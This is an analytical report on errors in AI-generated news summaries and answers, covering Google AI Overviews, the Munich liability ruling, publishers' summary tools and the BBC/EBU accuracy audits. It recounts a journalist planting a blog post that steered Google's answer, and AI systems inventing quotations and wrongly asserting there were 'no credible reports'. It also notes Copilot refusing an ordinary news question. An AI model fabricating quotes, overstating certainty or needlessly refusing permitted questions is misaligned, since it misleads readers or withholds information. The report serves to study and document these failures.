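In October 2025, a news summary on X attributed a policy of Nagahama, another Japanese city, to Kyoto. Kyoto's city government asked X to remove the summary, and X promptly did so and apologised, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Kyoto City Spread on X* (2025). The OECD labels its description of the case as AI-generated, so the details call for some caution. The mistake resembles Apple's false alert about Rafael Nadal, which attributed another person's news to him.

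### Glue, rocks and Google's explanation

Google gave AI Overviews to all its users in the United States in May 2024. Within two weeks people were sharing an answer that suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza and another to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google publicly explained what had gone wrong, and its explanation also fits many errors about news, although neither answer was a news summary.

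Google wrote in its blog post *AI Overviews* that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. Few serious pages addressed the question, a shortage Google called a "data void". One satirical article did address it, and a geological software company had republished the article on its website. Google's system found this page, and the model repeated it and linked to it. Republication probably made the problem worse, since a joke about rocks looks more like advice on a geology company's site than on a comedy site.

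The advice to use glue came from a discussion forum. Google said forums often contain first-hand experience, but conceded that some of the posts it had used were sarcastic or written by trolls.

Google also said that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because it had built them to show only what top search results support. By this account, the summaries are faithful to their sources, and errors come from misunderstood questions, misunderstood pages or a lack of good pages. The rocks answer fits this account because it reproduced its source. But a summary based on a misunderstood page is unfaithful to that page, and Google acknowledged a small number of these in the same post.

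Google's post also warned that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including ones with dangerous answers about smoking during pregnancy, depression and leaving dogs in cars. Google had an obvious interest in disowning the worst examples, but it admitted that the glue and rocks answers were real, and anyone can edit a screenshot. Repeating a search can't show whether a screenshot is real, because Google's answers vary.

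Google announced more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them. It improved detection of nonsensical questions so that they would not get an AI Overview, and limited the use of satire. It restricted user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of questions where they had been less helpful, and tightened the rules for health.

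The figures in the post give little information about accuracy. Google said its overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the passages that its search engine had long quoted from web pages, but published no accuracy rate for either. It also reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene content, among other things. An overview could name the wrong winner of an election without violating them.

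### Does Google still avoid hard news?

In the same post, Google wrote that it aimed "to not show AI Overviews for hard news topics", because answers about them have to be current and correct. It described this as an existing safeguard and did not define hard news.

Less than a year later, in March 2025, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) said only that "AI Overviews may not appear" for current events and breaking stories. This is weaker than the earlier aim of not showing them, because it commits Google to nothing. The same document introduced AI Mode, a version of search that answers nearly everything with AI text and takes follow-up questions. Google expected AI Mode to fall back on ordinary links when confidence in an answer was low, more often for current events, but also expected it to answer more questions over time.

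By October 2025 Google was using AI to write previews of trending topics in Discover, so it no longer regarded news as generally unsuitable for AI summaries. AI Overviews also appear in Search for at least some news questions.

Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, read that the wife of the wrestler Hulk Hogan might sue over his death. Punwasi had not known that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when he had died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared directly below it. The New York Times recounted the incident in an article that the Miami Herald republished in April 2026.

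Hogan's death was in the news again when Punwasi searched, and an answer that depends on whether a person is still alive needs the freshness that Google gave as its reason for caution. Google's 2024 aim therefore no longer describes the product reliably, though Google might object that this was not hard news, because Hogan had died in July and the question asked for a date rather than the day's events. Google may still withhold overviews for most breaking stories, but one search in Toronto cannot show how often it does, and neither of Google's documents includes a figure.

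Plenty of outlets had covered the death and the search engine had found one of them, so the cause was not a data void. Perhaps the model did not receive the Daily Mail article, or received it along with older pages that described Hogan as living. The answer made the error worse by claiming that no credible reports exist. A system would have to search every source to establish that, and the model receives only a handful of pages. "I did not find a report" would have been true, both here and in place of Google's false answer that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

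Punwasi noticed the mistake because the search results were still on the page. Without an AI Overview, those results would have shown that Hogan was dead, but not what day he died.

### Answers steered by planted pages

The satire about rocks misled Google unintentionally, but Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, thought that people could do so deliberately. In her view, a person could appear in Google's answers as an expert on something just by publishing a blog post that made the claim. Thomas Germain's blog post about an invented hot-dog championship tested this theory by listing ten "standout hot dog eaters" among technology journalists. Google's answer named about half a dozen journalists, and Germain said that Google presented the website's contents "as though it was God's own truth".

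Google replied that its protections keep the overwhelming majority of spam out of its results and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", according to the Miami Herald. It had said much the same about the rocks two years earlier. The reply is partly fair, because Germain's post had no competition from other rankings of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they eat. The prank does not show that one blog post could change Google's answer about a presidential election, which thousands of pages cover.

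However, news regularly produces questions that few pages answer. In the first hour after a shooting, a search for the suspect's name may find only rumours. A candidate for a town council may have only a campaign website. These searches are realistic, and someone may have a motive to plant an answer. In its 2025 document, Google reported improvements that limit AI Overviews where good information is scarce. Germain's question still got an answer, although it looks like a clear case for that limit.

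User posts also remain an important source. Across 5,380 citations in Oumi's tests for the New York Times, Facebook was the second most cited website and Reddit the fourth. This does not show that Google abandoned its 2024 restriction on user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. Nor does it show that user posts cause most errors. Oumi found that wrong answers cited Facebook only slightly more often than right ones (7% against 5%).

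### The Munich judgment

In May 2026 Munich's regional court rejected Google's argument that links protect it from liability for claims in an AI Overview (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned the reputation of two connected publishing companies, not a news story, but Google's defence would apply equally to a false summary about a person in the news.

The search combined the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. In January 2026 the overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and frequently changing names, and then gave readers advice on what to do. It linked to a law firm's warning as its source, but that warning was about a different business and mentioned neither of the two publishers.

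The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text changed sometime before the judgment, and later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

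Google's main defence was that it only ran a search engine, which displays other people's information. German courts have held search engines responsible for such material only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from. At the hearing, it added that users could compare the overview with the linked pages and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* called this "a fairly remarkable statement" from a company that had introduced the overviews so quickly. Google also pointed to customers' complaints on review sites about the publishers, and denied that the overview was clearly unlawful.

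The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google's system had written it in its own words, arranged it under its own headings and added advice. Above all, the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made, including the supposed connection to the other business. Google could have found these claims by comparing the overview with its sources, but the court noted that Google had not done so even after the complaints.

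The court accepted that users might be able to check the links and might even know that they should. But a person who makes a false statement normally remains liable for it even if others could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this to newspaper front pages, since some people read only the headline. The judges considered the overview complete in itself and saw nothing in it to suggest that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. They also found Google's position contradictory, because the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

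The court's finding that nothing suggested unreliability is surprising, because the overviews described by the New York Times carry an instruction to double-check. The judgment mentions a three-dot menu that opened further explanations. Perhaps the German overviews had no such instruction in January 2026, or it was not in the evidence before the court. Either way, the case does not settle whether a clear warning next to the answer would have changed the outcome. In 2024, The Decoder doubted that X's disclaimer could excuse false stories about celebrities, and no court has yet decided that question in the cases described here.

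PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists a gap in protection among the three main grounds of the decision. If only the linked pages' authors were liable, the publishers could not have sued anyone, because those authors had never made the false claims.

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and rejected the application for a few others. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the falsehood ordinary but the theory of direct liability new. The ruling's reach is limited for now because a court of first instance issued it under German law as an interim injunction, a fast order granted without a full trial. Google said it disagreed and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital.

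### Two responses compared

Google did much more about its launch errors than X did about its April stories. Google publicly explained two specific failures, named the kind of page behind each, and changed how its system chooses sources and which questions it answers. X reworded its disclaimer but kept the method that had produced the stories. Coverage in Mashable, Gizmodo and Engadget included no explanation from X.

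X has acted on individual complaints, as in Kyoto. In August 2024, after reports that the Grok chatbot was giving false ballot deadlines, the chief election officials of five US states wrote to Musk, and X responded by putting a link to the official site Vote.gov above replies about elections, according to CJR. A similar link to agency reports above stories about wars would have helped readers of the Iran headline. In the Munich case, by contrast, Google told the complainants to use a form and then asked them for more information while similar text was still appearing.

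Both companies also expect readers to check the summaries themselves. X's disclaimer implies this, and Google argued it in court. Checking is harder on X, because the attached posts may be the source of the error. An AI Overview links to pages outside Google, but in the Munich case those pages did not contain the claim, and a reader would have had to go through all of them to be sure.

### What a before-and-after account can establish

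Anecdotes about later failures cannot show whether Google's changes worked. Google claimed only to have limited answers that rely on a lone joke page, and a system that fails half as often will still produce such anecdotes. If Google had claimed to have stopped these answers entirely, Germain's prank would have refuted the claim.

The absence of new reports is even weaker evidence of success. Reporters lose interest as similar errors recur, and the April stories on X attracted attention partly because the feature was new. After Google's answer about eating rocks became famous, many people typed in the same question and journalists wrote about it. The web now has serious pages on whether to eat rocks, so a sensible answer today may owe more to the publicity than to Google's changes.

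Even if the summaries did improve, it would be hard to tell why. Google made more than a dozen changes at once and has since replaced the underlying model. In the Munich case, the overview changed after the publishers complained, but Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had altered the text. That revision may have happened without the complaint. The cause is clearer in the Kyoto case, where X deleted the summary at the city's request. This shows that a complaint can get a false story removed, but it isn't evidence that further false stories became less likely.

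A better test is to ask the product the same questions before and after a change and count the errors both times. Oumi did this with Google in October 2025 and February 2026, before and after a model upgrade. After the upgrade, a larger share of the answers were correct, but a larger share of those correct answers had links that did not fully support them.

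## Case reports: summaries published by news organisations

A publisher that summarises its own reporting avoids several of the problems that Apple, Google and X had, and can have someone who knows the story read each summary before publication. Several large publishers skipped this check and either relied on journalists to remove bad summaries after publication or tested the product before launch and then published its summaries without reviewing each one.

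### Bloomberg's bullet points

In January 2025 Bloomberg began placing three AI-written bullet points at the top of news stories on its terminal, the data service it sells to financial professionals. Roush reported in *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries* (2025) that Bloomberg's subject experts evaluated the bullets to refine the model. Such evaluation can improve later summaries, but it does not stop a bad one from reaching readers.

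By the end of March, Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen summaries, according to a New York Times report that Roush quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (2025). One accompanied Bloomberg's scoop on Donald Trump's car tariffs. The article correctly said that Trump would announce them as soon as that day, but a bullet point in the AI-generated summary gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. The error matters because the product is for people who trade on such dates.

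The Washington Times (2025) searched Google and found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary. One summary, about a sale of steel mills, wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Another gave a start date for tariffs without attributing it to anyone. This count is lower than the New York Times's, but the two are compatible because a search engine misses some pages and Bloomberg may have corrected some summaries without removing them.

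Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. The company publishes thousands of articles a day, according to the New York Times report as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, and Darcy (2025) wrote in *Bloomberg and the Bots* that most stories carried the feature. If Bloomberg published only 1,000 summaries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean ten failures daily, or roughly 700 between the launch and the end of March. Three dozen corrections is about a twentieth of that. Journalists may have caught most of the failures before publication, many may have been too minor to correct, or nobody may have noticed them.

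Bloomberg also said that journalists had "full control over whether a summary appears", before and after publication, but staff told Darcy's newsletter, Status, that they could not stop the feature from publishing errors. Both statements could be true if a summary appears unless someone removes it. Journalists would then have control in principle, but would have to use it in the minutes around publication, when reporters on breaking stories have the least time.

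Bloomberg corrected or removed the faulty summaries one at a time, added a notice to each affected story, and defended the feature.

### Features that bypassed editors

On 3 March 2025 the Los Angeles Times introduced "Insights", which added an AI-written summary and differing views to opinion pieces. Futurism reported that the paper's journalists had no input into the counter-arguments.

One set of AI notes appeared on a column by Gustavo Arellano, published a week earlier. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK*, the column marked 100 years since the Californian city of Anaheim threw out four council members linked to the Ku Klux Klan, and it called the group's presence a "stain". The AI note said that local histories sometimes present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven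 movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

New York Times journalist Ryan Mac drew attention on Bluesky to the note, and some readers cancelled their subscriptions, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The Los Angeles Times removed the feature from the column one day after launch, TheWrap reported in *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

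A month later, managing editor Hector Becerra told staff that the note "did not defend the KKK", but that people had misread it because of its passive, almost backwards wording, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. The text gives his reading some support, since it attributed the view to others and criticised them in its last four words. Arellano observed that news reports had quoted only part of the note. In shortening it, journalists lost a qualification, much as AI summaries do with articles.

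But Becerra's defence is also an argument for editing. A fact-checker might have passed the note, but an editor would probably have seen that it was too unclear for a column about the Klan. In April the paper was still using Insights on other opinion pieces, though not on news stories.

In 2024, Politico ran AI-generated "Live Summaries" of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of its home page. The journalists' union took the company to arbitration. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an account by the union, NewsGuild, says the arbitrator found that the summaries had been published without human editing, outside the normal content system, and that Politico had not corrected their factual errors. Talking Biz News reported that one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's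 stylebook bars. The union alleged that Politico had removed these errors without telling readers.

MediaPost's *AI Fail*, a commentary on Nieman Lab's reporting about the case, gives a slightly different account, in which the tool was subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. The two accounts are compatible if editors were reading text that was already live. The arbitrator acknowledged that AI is faster than people, but ruled that on accuracy and accountability, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

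Politico's management argued that its normal editorial standards did not cover such experiments, as Roush reported in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (2025). Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz made this argument about a second tool, Report Builder, which used Politico's archive to write policy reports for subscribers. He said the tool sat "outside the newsroom" and that its output was not an article. Subscribers still got the reports under Politico's brand, with citations to its journalists' work, though the distinction may matter within the company.

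In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024. Unlike readers, the union could force Politico to act because its contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight of them.

### The Washington Post's failed tests

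The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the paper's reporting into an audio programme tailored to each listener, even though most scripts had failed its pre-launch tests. Testers judged whether each script was publishable, and between 68% and 84% failed in three rounds, according to an internal review obtained by Tani (2025) and reported in *‘Iterate through’*.

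The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious errors. But the review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended going ahead, with a label calling the tool a work in progress, and the Post released it as a beta in December 2025.

Within days, staff were reporting invented and misattributed quotations, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position. The Post's head of standards, Karen Pensiero, told colleagues that the mistakes had been "frustrating for all of us". Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reported that some on the product side saw the mistakes as a normal part of testing a new feature. The Post's app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material,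 according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). X gave its users similar advice, but checking sources is even less practical for someone listening to a podcast in the car.

Editors cannot review every script when scripts are personalised, and the same is true of Apple's notifications. The Post could have generated one AI script per story, had an editor approve it, and varied only which stories each listener heard. That would have been less personal, but an editor could have removed an invented quotation before anyone heard it.

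### Approval before publication

*BBC to launch new Generative AI pilots to support news production* (Talfan Davies, 2025) describes the BBC's "At a glance" pilot, in which journalists use a single approved prompt to generate bullet-point summaries of longer articles, then review and edit every summary before publication. The BBC also promised to tell readers where it had used AI. A summary does not appear unless someone approves it, whereas Bloomberg's staff described a system that published errors they could not stop.

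The pilot covers only selected stories, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). This keeps the extra work small. A second pilot, Style Assist, is a harder test. It rewrites stories from a local reporting service in the BBC's house style, and a senior journalist checks each draft. The reporting service supplies hundreds of stories a day, although the first phase involved only teams in Wales and the east of England. Both pilots had gone live by mid-August 2025, as Talfan Davies noted in *BBC to launch new Generative AI (Gen AI) football pilot* (2025).

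The BBC said it would collect data on where the tools fell short and use the results to decide on any wider rollout. It has published no error or correction figures for "At a glance", so although the pilot's procedure was careful, we can't tell how well it works. The lack of a known scandal is only weak evidence that it does, because a small pilot with a low error rate might produce none even without review.

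McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent that turns its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. In April 2026 the Bee published an AI version of a story about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, and one sentence in it conflated the experiences of different accusers. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the AI version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

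After someone noticed, the Bee removed the line without a correction. McClatchy's head of local news, Greg Farmer, said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and an editor had only found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by Farmer's account, the reviewers approved a sentence that another editor then considered too unclear to keep. They may have missed the ambiguity because a reporter who remembers which woman said what can read the right meaning into an unclear sentence. Merging two people's statements is also a common AI error, which Xia and colleagues found repeatedly in browser summaries.

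The Daily Beast experimented with AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. It set up guardrails, but there too an error "crept through" (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). "Guardrails" can mean anything from a line in the prompt to an editor's approval, so this case is weaker evidence about human review than the Bee's.

### A summary that became a quotation

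AI summaries can also mislead readers when journalists use them in their reporting. On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an article that falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties turncoats. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, used. The article ran on page A7 and stayed online uncorrected until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

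The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced, said the Times had "learned" of the error but did not say from whom. It put the responsibility on the reporter, who "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". The Times replaced the invented words with words from a speech Poilievre gave in April.

The text might have been acceptable as a summary. "Poilievre has criticised politicians who change parties" could be a fair account of his views, but putting a paraphrase in quotation marks presents it as his exact words. Quotation marks also make an error harder for an editor to catch, because editors normally assume that a bureau chief has heard a quotation or read it in a transcript, and nothing on the page would have suggested otherwise.

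It is unclear what the Times changed as a result. In May it emailed freelancers to remind them of its ban on AI-generated material. Pugliese published the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. A spokesperson told CJR that the email was unrelated to recent events, and a policy for freelancers would not have applied to the bureau chief.

### What an editor can catch

Many of these errors involved only a few words, such as a date, a union's position or the name of a speaker. Someone with the article open can check three bullet points against it in a couple of minutes. A human reviewer can also notice problems other than factual errors, such as the tone of the Klan note. A named editor who has to approve the text has a personal reason to read it carefully.

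Checking summaries is more manageable than their volume suggests, at least for a large publisher. Checking 1,000 summaries at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four people. A local paper with one editor on duty could not spare that time, but it also publishes far fewer stories.

Speed is a bigger problem, because a summary is most useful when news has just broken, which is also when editors are busiest. For an ordinary article, the publisher can post the story first and add the summary a few minutes later, once someone has checked it. Delaying summaries is harder in a live feed like Politico's, because people read it to follow the event as it happens.

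Lapses in reviewers' attention are harder to fix by hiring more people. A reporter's rough draft often shows where the writer was unsure, but AI text is usually as fluent where it is wrong as where it is right. An editor who has approved fifty good summaries may read the next one less closely. CJR suggested that McClatchy's tool had created a new layer of work, in which journalists search for mistakes they would never have made themselves. A wrong summary might also distort the reviewer's memory of the article, a possibility that later experiments bear on. None of these publishers has reported how many errors its reviewers caught or missed, so the size of the problem is unknown.

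More specific checks may help. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Hilke Schellmann and Loreben Tuquero described a layered process that included checking quotations against documents. Software can do part of this by searching a transcript for the exact words. Such a search would have shown that the word "turncoats" was not in Poilievre's April speech. It would not have caught the Bee's error if the words were genuine but attributed to the wrong woman.

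### Why publishers' errors are easier to count

The New York Times could count Bloomberg's bad summaries because Bloomberg announced its corrections. No one could count Apple's false alerts this way, because they became public only when someone took a screenshot. News organisations usually have a policy of disclosing corrections to readers, but Apple and Google have published no comparable record for their summaries. A tally of known errors would therefore make the more open companies look worse.

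But publishers do not always follow their own policies. CJR considered the Bee's silent deletion an apparent violation of McClatchy's rules, and the public learned of the Washington Post's test results from a leak. The number of corrections depends on how many errors a publisher makes, how many of them readers or staff notice, and how many the publisher chooses to announce.

Correction rates can also be misleading. By December 2025, Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under human editors' supervision, and one had a minor correction, according to Semafor. That is a rate of at least 9%, far above the 1% of summaries that Bloomberg said fell short of its standards. The difference does not show that Business Insider's editors made its text less accurate, because a full story contains more claims than three bullet points, one correction among so few stories could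 be chance, and editors who read closely will find more to correct.

The internal figures from Bloomberg and the Washington Post are also hard to compare. The Post's testers failed any script they had doubts about, while Bloomberg has not explained how it decides whether a summary meets its standards.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of AI mistakes in journalism, which Tobitt introduced in *AI journalism mistakes* (2026). It includes the Poilievre quotation, as well as articles by invented freelancers and by writers who broke their editors' rules by using AI. The list is useful for finding cases but not for working out error rates.

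## Audits in which journalists graded the answers

Case reports give few error rates, and most of those cited above came from the companies being criticised. Since late 2024, broadcasters and journalism researchers have measured error rates themselves by asking AI products questions about the news and grading the answers. Nearly all of these audits test chatbots, because outsiders can collect a chatbot's answers at will, which they can't do with Apple's notification summaries.

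### The BBC's first round

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave all four access to its website and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who were experts in the subjects then reviewed the answers, according to Owen (2025).

Journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. Digital Content Next (2025) reported that the share was 91% when smaller faults were included. In one answer, Gemini wrongly stated that Britain's National Health Service discourages vaping as a way to stop smoking. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced a factual error, according to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) adds that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the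 article.

The BBC published these results on 11 February 2025, less than four weeks after Apple suspended its news summaries. Deborah Turness, who ran BBC News, said AI companies were "playing with fire", Press Gazette reported.

### Twenty-two broadcasters and 30 questions

The BBC then joined the EBU to find out whether the problem went beyond one broadcaster and one language. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. They agreed on 30 core questions based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers did not consider the questions' difficulty.

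Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the same four assistants and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The published percentages are based on 2,709 answers to the core questions, graded by 271 journalists. The journalists also graded 353 answers to extra questions about local and national stories.

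The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They judged whether its facts were right, whether quotations matched their source, whether the cited pages supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also judged whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context to understand it. On each point they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".

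The graders counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and they could be strict about this. One BBC question was about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court quashed after more than 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after Sullivan was exonerated, but the BBC article said they had done so during the appeal. Many readers would not notice the difference. The BBC's grader called the sentence "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police", presumably because it implied that the police had waited for the court.

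The headline figure was 45%, the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one point. Including minor issues, the share was 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The 45% can therefore include answers that told readers nothing false, because an answer without a link to any specific page automatically had a significant sourcing issue. The 20% is closer to what most people would mean by an error rate, and it includes misquotations. The table uses the EBU's published counts for each assistant and separates factual errors from misquotations.

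| Share of answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Facts, not counting quotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Poor sourcing gave Gemini by far the worst total, though it had the fewest significant factual errors. In 42% of its answers it linked to no specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, for example, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

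The EBU suspects that its own instructions contributed to Gemini's 76% rate of significant issues. The instructions said to use a broadcaster's reporting, and Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Few ordinary users would give that instruction, so the 76% may overstate how often they would have encountered a significant issue. The rate across the other three assistants was about 34%.

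Copilot's weakness was context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot giving the shortest answers of the four assistants. News summaries are even shorter, so they may also lack context.

### Which questions went wrong

Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which requires a judgment on a story that changed from week to week. They also found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, even though that question has a numerical answer. The rate was only 9% for answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

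The earthquake had happened two months before the test, but the web still held reports from every stage of the story. Several assistants mentioned an early estimate from the United States Geological Survey of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this was a forecast with a 35% probability, according to the agency's model. Perplexity added only that the figures were not officially confirmed, which could suggest that officials were still counting that many bodies.

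Old pages also caused errors about who held an office. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to a Finnish or Dutch broadcaster. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death.

Other errors came from leaving out part of a statistic. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader would conclude that climate change had worsened about one event in nine, rather than most of those investigated.

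The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 core and extra questions, or 0.5%. In one refusal, Copilot told the broadcaster NRK that the Frosta case was off limits. The case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was accused of abusing patients, was one of the biggest stories in Norway. The EBU suggested that the topic of abuse may have triggered a safety rule. If so, the rule prevented a useful answer, while the assistants still gave wrong answers to questions about the pope and the earthquake.

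The organisers also considered testing Google's AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for current news questions, including most of the 30. This is better evidence that Google was still limiting AI Overviews on news in 2025 than the company's own statements are, though the EBU gave no exact count.

### What improved between the rounds

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results can be compared across them. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, a drop too large to be due to sampling error.

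Much of the improvement came from presentation. The share of answers with significant problems telling fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with significant problems of missing context fell from 22% to 13%. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 to one. Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a change that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Gemini's accuracy improved most, with its share falling from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, which is unsurprising because it ran on GPT-4o both times.

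Two changes in method skew the comparison between the 2024 and 2025 results in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in 2024 and free ones in 2025, which may have hidden some progress. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing when the assistants answered. Because assistants struggle most with such stories, the second test was probably easier.

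Companies also replace their models faster than journalists can grade the answers. Graders reported that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours. The EBU's percentages describe chatbots as they were in spring 2025, but it published them on 21 October 2025, when free users of ChatGPT already had a version of GPT-5. Chatbots have probably become more accurate since then. Suzgun and colleagues found that the best ones correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news in an automated test in February 2026.

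### Are broadcasters fair judges?

The graders knew they were reading AI text, but not which assistant had written it. Someone told to look for faults in AI text will probably find more than someone reading the same words in a newspaper. The organisers could have tested for this by mixing in some summaries written by journalists. Without them, nobody knows how many human summaries would fail on the same scale. Missing context is especially hard to judge without this comparison, because any short news item leaves out most of the background.

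The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. AI answers compete with them for readers, and the report calls for more control over how AI companies use their journalism, more prominent links to it and attention from regulators. CBC/Radio-Canada had a more direct conflict of interest, because its journalists graded ChatGPT's answers and it is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Radio-Canada calculated that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were from Wikipedia. The EBU acknowledged that the lawsuit might explain this, if OpenAI was avoiding the plaintiffs' articles.

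Some of the criteria measure harm to broadcasters more than harm to readers. SVT was troubled that Gemini listed it among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. That could damage SVT's reputation for impartiality, but a reader who wanted to know about Orbán would not be much worse informed.

However, many of the faults left little room for bias, such as links that didn't exist or claims that Francis was still pope. The broadcasters also reported the improvement between rounds, which did not help their case. Their project teams rechecked every issue graders had marked as significant, which should have removed some unfair ratings. The teams did not give the same attention to answers marked as good, so errors that the first grader missed were probably counted as passes.

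Differences between broadcasters are a larger source of uncertainty. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, although all used the same core questions. Each graded about 120 answers, too many for chance alone to produce such a gap. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or have fewer good pages to draw on. Some newsrooms may also have graded more strictly. Each broadcaster graded only its own set, so the data don't show how much each factor contributed. Having two newsrooms that share a language grade each other's answers would have shown how much the results depend on the grader.

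This makes the audit better at showing which faults are common than at measuring their exact rate. Sourcing was the most frequent problem overall, and every assistant gave answers with significant factual errors. The method cannot establish whether the true figure for a typical reader was 45%, 35% or 55%.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill, identifying the news article an excerpt came from. Its researchers chose 20 publishers, selected ten articles at random from each and copied an excerpt from every article. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

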